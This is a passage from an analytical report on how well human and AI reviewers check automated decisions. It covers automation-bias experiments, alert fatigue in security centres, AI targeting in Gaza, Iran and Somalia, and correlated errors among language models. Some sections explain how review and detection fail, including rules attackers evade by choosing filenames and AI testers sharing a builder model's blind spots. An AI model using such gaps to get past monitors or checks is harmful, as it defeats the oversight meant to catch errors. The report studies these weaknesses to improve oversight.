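The 44% and 45% in the last row of the table can't serve as rates of rejecting right advice, because people who already had the right answer had no reason to switch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this row algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, counting all 229 trials without a switch as rejections would mean that cadets ignored right advice almost nine times in ten. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so many of them probably had the right answer before the AI confirmed it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

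The cadets paid more attention than the public to the quality of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had extensive training and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI helped its cadets, but the comparison with the public can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered, were better at the task from the start and took the survey three years after the public did. The design also left out omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could revise an answer.

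### Evidence that soldiers distrust AI

The strongest evidence against automation bias in the military comes from two Israeli experiments reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The experiments used a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses to choose targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

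*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information closed the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, often without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

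The experiments used many more soldiers than other work in the field, and their setting was closer to real targeting than aircraft silhouettes are. But they compared trust in a machine with trust in a person and did not measure how many errors people catch. Officers could trust the system less than a human colleague and still approve many of its wrong targets. Adding detail closed the gap in trust, which could lower the miss rate if the detail helps officers judge a target, or raise it if the detail only makes the system look thorough.

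An Australian experiment found neither bias. Dobos and colleagues showed video scenes to 81 officer cadets, who had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly soldiers. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The object the person was holding mattered much more. In one set of clips, cadets made far more wrong decisions when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

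The labels might have helped prevent that mistake, but the cadets seem to have relied on their own eyes. They had heard beforehand that the labels could be inaccurate. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers warn against assuming that AI labels would have no influence in a real battle.

### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured and what participants could check for themselves.

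| Experiment | How participants could check the advice | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Against a table and a set of rules | Wrong figures accepted and right figures rejected |
| Horowitz and Kahn | By looking at a partly hidden aircraft for a few seconds | Answers changed after advice from an AI or a human |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | The same, using only the easier rounds to test for bias | Answers changed after right and wrong AI advice |
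| Dobos and colleagues | By watching the scene | Correct decisions with right, wrong or no labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Through the information supplied with the target | Willingness to approve a strike, by source |

Some of the difference probably comes from how well people can do the task without the machine. People who can do it themselves have something to compare the advice with. In the nine-country survey, those who did better in practice changed their answers less often. A review of experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found a similar pattern. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Five of the nine had used online workers, who had little knowledge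 of the task or stake in it and were often trying to finish quickly.

Experts can also trust AI too little. A 2023 National Intelligence University monograph reports that self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms, but that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations better.

High stakes could make people more cautious, as the result on collateral damage suggests. It may also matter which choice requires action. In the emissions task, accepting the AI's figure was easier than correcting it. Approving a strike means taking responsibility for killing someone, which an officer can avoid by refusing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. A reluctant officer and a lazy annotator might therefore both be choosing the option that involves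 less effort or blame.

None of these experiments can reproduce the conditions of war. Participants' decisions kill nobody, and participants are not tired, short of time for weeks or under orders from a commander who wants more targets. Reports from the field differ from the Israeli experiment. In *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare*, Serhan (2024) writes that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested bombing targets.

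These accounts are also open to dispute. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this is probably wrong and say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been following policy rather than showing bias. The miss rate could be high in either case, but commanders would have to correct a bad policy.

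### Two mistaken shootdowns

The official accounts of two air defence disasters are somewhat more complicated than the story often told about them, that one came from too much trust in a machine and the other from too little. Both disasters involved older automated systems rather than modern AI.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Army's guidance made automatic mode the default, and its training relied on rote drills that taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

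In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives a more complicated account of the F-18. He explains that after the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they put the launchers on standby but kept the system in automatic mode. Radio interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

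The officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. This was a mistake about the machine's settings as well as a failure to question its output, and the precaution taken after the first shootdown had made it possible. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and failing to prepare people to supervise it. In the early 1990s he had argued, without success, for caution with the automatic mode.

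On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. By their account, the crew rejected correct information from Aegis.

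Before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its crew misread or disregarded correct data from the ship's Aegis system, but they had no correct classification to reject. In his review of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate. He also wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this decision remained a matter for human judgement.

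In Crowe's account of the last minutes, the crew trusted a wrong reading and later went against correct data. A crew member picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Flight 655 was not sending that signal. The equipment was probably still pointed at the airfield the airliner had left, where it may have picked up another aircraft. Later, another crew member reported that the airliner was descending, although the system's data showed it climbing. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain gave the order to fire.

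The captain had less than five minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. A crew that expected an attack may have interpreted the data to fit that expectation, as confirmation bias would predict. Crowe thought the correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision, and he cleared the crew of blame. He headed the military whose ship had fired, so his judgement deserves some scepticism. Even so, he recommended changing the display to state whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the right data had been too hard to read.

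Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the two disasters to argue that organisations can build in a preference for the machine, as the Army did, or for human judgement, as the Navy did. The Army's preference is well documented, but the evidence for the Navy's is weaker because the training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's shootdown. The two disasters also can't show which preference is safer, because nobody knows how many other shootdowns each preference prevented.

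### When a person improves on the machine

Because people can reject right advice as well as miss wrong advice, a reviewer can add errors to a system's output. Let r be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If every rejection of a right output leads to a wrong decision, the share of final decisions that are wrong is:

e × m + (1 − e) × r

The reviewer improves on the machine only if they catch more errors than they add. This requires e × (1 − m) to be greater than (1 − e) × r, where e is the machine's error rate, m is the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and r is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Improving on the machine becomes harder as its error rate falls, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil.

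The table compares two hypothetical reviewers, showing the share of wrong decisions each makes when reviewing a poor system and a good one. The suspicious reviewer misses 20% of the machine's errors and rejects 15% of its correct outputs, while the trusting reviewer misses 35% of the errors and rejects 8% of the correct outputs. The poor system is wrong in four cases out of seven, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

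| Reviewer | System wrong in 57% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 18% | 15% |
| Trusting | 23% | 8% |
| None | 57% | 1% |

Both reviewers help a great deal with the poor system, where suspicion is useful. They do more harm than good when the system is good, and the suspicious reviewer does the most harm. The finding that sceptics of AI were more accurate therefore calls for caution, because they judged figures that were wrong more often than right, which would be a terrible record for a real product. The same suspicion might lower accuracy with a system that rarely fails.

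Research on how well people and AI work together has had mixed results. Some studies that Beck and colleagues review found that the two can work well together at evaluating text, labelling data and extracting medical information. When people correct an AI's labels, the result can be more accurate than the AI alone, and faster and cheaper than people working alone. Other studies found that teams became less accurate when tasks were complex or uncertain, and that a biased algorithm could strengthen people's own biases more than another person would. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, participants got about two-thirds of their judgements right, while the fake AI was right in only three of the seven scored cases. But no group worked without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

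Counting wrong decisions also treats all errors as equally bad. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation to strike loses the army an opportunity it may get again, while approving a wrong one kills people who should not have died. A reviewer who adds many harmless errors but stops a few deadly ones could therefore be worth having, even with a very accurate system. But rejecting a machine's output can be dangerous too. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an aircraft even though the correct data showed it climbing away from the height at which they feared an attack.

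## Why review weakens under false alarms, volume and speed

Participants in the automation-bias experiments judged only a handful of cases each, and the machine was often wrong in half of them or more. Someone who reviews alarms for a living may face thousands in a day, nearly all of them false. Even a careful reviewer with no bias will miss more without enough time to check every case.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

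Suppose a detection system examines 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 99% of the real threats, producing 99 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, producing 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer. In words, the probability that an alarm is real equals the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm, true or false. If R stands for a real threat, A for an alarm, and the vertical bar for "given":

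P(R | A) = P(A | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | not R) × P(not R)]

P(R | A) = 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098, or just under 1%

People often confuse the share of real threats that the system flags, which is 99%, with the share of flagged cases that are real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a medical test with the same rates and admitted that the result had surprised him too.

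*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses a form of Bayes' rule that is easier to work out in one's head. The odds of a real threat after an alarm equal the odds before it times the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. Before the alarm, the odds are 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies them by 99, which makes them 1 to 101. The alarm is strong evidence, but a real threat was so unlikely beforehand that the alarm is probably still false.

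Catching the one threat the system misses would barely change this. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Even the worst of these detectors is useful, because it narrows 1,000,000 cases to about 10,000 and misses only one real threat. But someone still has to review those 10,000 cases.

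Axelsson applied the calculation to a small computer network that logs a million entries a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten entries. Even if software caught every break-in, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no measurements of this, but he noted that security specialists had long known that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system was during the day, when guards were used to false alarms.

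### Alert fatigue in network security

Many organisations now have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch for attacks on its network. Analysts who get too many false alerts tend to miss real attacks, a problem called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue by three measures: how often analysts mistake harmless alerts for attacks, what share of alerts they never judge, and how far their accuracy falls during a shift.

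*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were meant to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate detector of the same activity would still raise those alerts, because only the reason behind the activity makes it harmless.

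Analysts cope in ways that create new gaps. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they skim for alerts marked severe, rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, or suppress whole categories of alerts.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied suppression in SigmaHQ, a public library of detection rules. When a rule keeps raising false alarms about a backup program, for example, someone can add an exclusion to make the rule ignore that program. Over nine years, contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the library's only defence against a technique as when other rules also covered it.

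Each exclusion may have been sensible when somebody added it, but removing it requires finding out why it was there and whether anything now depends on it, and nobody is assigned to do that. An attacker may also be able to use an exclusion. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location just by choosing the right filename. The study covers a public library, so it can't show how many companies have these gaps or how often attackers exploit them. It cites a test on a live company network in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules.

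### How much time a reviewer has

The average time available for each case is easy to calculate:

minutes per case = reviewers × hours worked by each × 60 ÷ cases

Five reviewers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes between them, or about 14 seconds for each of the 10,098 alarms in the earlier example. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, they can check only 240 alarms. If they picked those at random, they would find about 2 of the 99 real threats. Checking every alarm in the same eight hours would take about 210 reviewers.

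The effect of this shortage depends on what happens to a case that nobody checks. In network security, analysts usually don't act on an unchecked alarm, so a real attack can continue. When a system recommends people to arrest or bomb, an officer may approve a recommendation without checking it, so an error by the system can get the wrong person arrested or bombed. Only approving such an error counts towards the miss rate m, because the alarm about a real attack was correct.

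The miss rate, m, can rise quickly when reviewers run short of time. Suppose they check as many cases as they have time for and approve the rest. If they miss 37% of the errors in the cases they check, as in the earlier example, they miss 69% of all errors when they have half the time they need and 94% when they have a tenth of it.

Real reviewers may skim every case instead, and there is less evidence on how their accuracy changes as they speed up. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy declines over a shift, but the research they cite as evidence of this decline reports analysts' own impressions. More time is not always enough. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent almost a minute on each figure and still missed most of the errors that broke a rule.

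A team that can't check every alert can at least start with the most suspicious ones. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that ranks alerts using simple clues, such as whether an alert is rare and whether several different alerts appear on one computer within a short time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but together on one machine they could indicate malicious software.

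Across eight datasets, the method ranked a randomly chosen true alarm above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. Ranking by severity alone did so 72% of the time, and a random order would do so half the time. At these rates, a true alarm in the example would have, on average, about 800 of the 9,999 false alarms ahead of it, compared with 2,800 when ranked by severity and 5,000 in random order.

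Ranking therefore saves a lot of work, but the five reviewers would still need more than three days to check 800 alarms. They might do better in practice, because an attack often triggers several alerts and analysts need to notice only one. Most of the data came from test networks rather than real companies, and the researchers evaluated the ranking without testing how well analysts performed with it.

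Better ranking or more staff can help with volume, but neither helps much when a single decision has to be made within seconds. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine does not make the machine safer and can overload someone already under stress. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. But engineers can test a launch repeatedly and see whether it worked, whereas people may still disagree long after a strike about whether the target was legitimate.

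### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media to suggest targets such as tunnels and rockets. Lavender suggests people to target by scoring how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A person's score can rise if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often change phone numbers. Intelligence analysts vet the suggestions from both systems, and a senior officer adds the approved targets to a list called the target bank.

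A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine generated 100 a day. That would be about 730 times as many, though Kohavi had strongly supported the technology and was boasting about it.

The news site +972 first reported on Lavender in April 2024. Its sources said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

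An error rate of 10% among the people flagged is different from a false-positive rate of 10%. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 adults includes 30,000 militants. If a system flagged 30,000 people and 10% of them were not militants, it would put 3,000 civilians on a list of people to kill, even though its false-positive rate, about 3 in every 1,000 civilians, would be impressive by most standards.

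The Israeli military told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives. It said the tools had made a human-led process more accurate and minimised harm to civilians. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the early reports of checks lasting seconds. They cite the Post's investigation, in which people familiar with the process said vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But the same investigation supports part of the earlier account. At the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, and a soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming the predictions.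 A 20-second check may not have been the norm, but some targets seem to have received very little scrutiny.

Staff numbers alone don't explain this. The military said in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, or about 440 a day since the war began. The target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had spent eight hours a day vetting targets, they would have had more than five staff hours per target. If only one in ten had done this work, they would still have had about half an hour. These rough averages hide busy days, but they suggest that commanders' decisions about how much evidence to require mattered as much as the number of targets.

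Software also replaced slower ways of checking. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit estimated how many residents remained by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower. Buildings with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less received a green light, and a commander then decided whether to bomb. A soldier in the unit pointed out that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. He said calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

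### Maven

Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017, originally used AI to search drone footage for possible targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. The system can list and rank targets, propose which unit should attack and with what weapon, and then use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

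Detecting something is only part of finding a legitimate target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which blew off the arm of a man named Barakat and killed two of his friends. Barakat said they were on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

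Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff reviewing the same number of targets has to check each one less thoroughly unless reviewing becomes correspondingly faster. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran in 2026, or about 340 a day. If 20 people working 12 hours each had to review them all, they would have about 42 minutes of staff time per target, while 2,000 people would have about 70 hours. This is only an illustration, because planners can prepare targets before a war and other staff may review them too.

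Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. Speed has a military benefit if it stops an opponent from moving or rebuilding its weapons. Critics quoted by Klare worry that human approval will become a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports similar warnings at a September hearing in Washington in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The time saved on collecting data could go into checking it, but that depends on how many more targets commanders ask for.

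### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Maven reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) uses records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row is derived from the two above it.

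| Airwars' records | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence. Only about nine of the 64 strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

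The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the government loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. The analysis acknowledges such factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

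The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that Airwars records both strikes the United States has declared and strikes others attribute to it. An apparent jump from 20 strikes in 2022 to 47 in 2023 probably came from people attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' estimates also change. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum for Somalia since 2007 as 71 deaths, but the new analysis counts at least 104 in just four of those years. The US military's official count in 2020 was two.

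Early versions of Maven were often inaccurate, with detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had collected much of the footage used to train those versions. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia. The records support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Determining its effect would require a list of which strikes used Maven and what people knew before each one.

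### Could more lawful targets mean more destruction?

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI could make war more destructive even if every target were lawful. The laws of war never require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. AI weakens that last limit. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day.

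The expected-harm formula counts only errors, so it leaves out the harm in this argument. A lawful strike may still kill civilians, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. In Shereshevsky's example, the number of available targets rises about 180-fold. If the army struck them all, civilian harm per strike would have to fall by more than 99% to keep total civilian harm the same.

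The number of strikes an army carries out cannot exceed the number of lawful targets, the number it can find and attack, or the number its leaders want to attack. Finding targets faster leads to more strikes only if finding them was the bottleneck. An army that has run out of bombs, or whose leaders want a limited campaign, would have a longer list of targets but might not carry out more strikes.

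Gaza provides some evidence that finding targets can be the bottleneck. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that Israel's target bank ran low and that the Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue without a break. But Israel also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. A former legal adviser to the military said that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the later war. That change could have greatly increased the death toll however the targets were found, although some of the Post's sources thought automation had encouraged the change.

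Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without such systems. Without them, armies might attack as many targets as people could find, or bomb whole areas because they lacked precise targets. Supporters also argue that finding targets faster saves lives by shortening wars. To test these claims, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without AI, including their length and the rules commanders followed.

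Shereshevsky and Shany consider remedies such as presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either could restore some of the restraint that slow human work once imposed, but Shereshevsky warns that the defending side might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

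## Why checkers and systems fail at the same time

An organisation can try to catch missed errors by adding a second reviewer or another AI system as a check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same errors. If they do, two checks give little more protection than one. The organisation may even become less careful, because two approvals look reassuring.

### What a second reviewer adds

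Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated record that both consult. The share of errors that both miss is then about:

c × m + ((1 − c) × m)²

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and c is the share of misses that come from the shared cause. If m is 10% and c is 50%, two reviewers let through 5.25% of errors, more than five times the rate for two independent reviewers. A third reviewer who consults the same record would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all three miss 5% of errors. Three independent reviewers would let through only 0.1%.

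In some of the wrongful arrests, the same resemblance led both the face search and the witness at the line-up to the wrong person. The people who reviewed the target in Minab shared a false premise.

Reviewers can fail together without sharing a source, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two reviewers each catch every error in the easy half of the cases but miss 20% of the errors in the hard half, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses within the hard half are independent, 4% of the errors there will get past both reviewers. That is 2% of all errors, twice the 1% we would expect if their misses were independent across all cases.

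### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Similarly, a pollster learns less about a country from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. The errors of the two reviewers with a shared cause have a correlation of about 0.47, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent reviewers.

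| Correlation of errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Adding judges can't raise their effective number above 1 ÷ r, where r is the average correlation between judges. The formula describes how much averaging the judges' answers reduces error. Two groups with the same r can still differ in how likely all their judges are to be wrong at once, so the formula can't be used to calculate that chance.

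### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

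Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are tempting, so two students would also choose the same ones more often than by chance. And if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models.

Copies of a single model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 68% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70% of the time. Using 40 copies made no difference. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, at which ten forecasters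 would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

The researchers traced much of the correlation to the further training that developers often give a model, after it has learned from text, to favour the kinds of answers that raters prefer. In one larger model, this step raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. As a result, a group of ten copies went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters to 1.3. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, so the correlation may be higher than it would be on other subjects.

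Using models from many companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

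Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as the panel of nine models. That comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli simulated the human panels from the same annotators' answers. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent judges on a different test with fixed answers.

A panel can still be useful. On the sentence task, the panel was right 72% of the time, compared with an average of 68% for the nine models individually. The best single model did as well as the panel, but an organisation may not know in advance which model is best.

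### When AI writes, tests and defends the same software

Software engineers have long hoped to make systems more reliable by having several teams write a program to the same specification, running the versions side by side, and using the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 programmers, who wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

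*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It tested 48 working programs, written by at most 23 models in three programming languages, on a million cases each. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

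Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, each group would have failed less than once on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independence would have allowed.

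These experiments compare programs with one another. A company may also use related models to write its software, defend it and search it for flaws. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such models may share blind spots, so the tester would overlook the very flaws that the builder tends to create. The chance that a flaw escapes is:

(builder's average flaw rate × tester's average miss rate) + covariance

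The covariance is positive when the builder creates more flaws in the places where the tester misses more of them. The hard cases in the earlier example make it positive, and shared training could increase it.

Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this across all three roles and proposes a test. Researchers would compare how often the tester misses flaws the builder introduced with how often it misses flaws someone else planted. If the two rates are equal, the builder and tester are independent in this respect.

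Without that comparison, good results can be misleading. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 artificial flaws, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. This is strong evidence that AI systems can find flaws, but it doesn't show how well a model would find flaws that a related model had written.

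### AI auditors that trust another tool

Two checkers also lose their independence if one relies on the other's report. Many AI systems that audit code receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those notes are wrong. They gave 11 AI configurations pairs of functions (small units of a program), one with a security flaw and the other with that flaw repaired.

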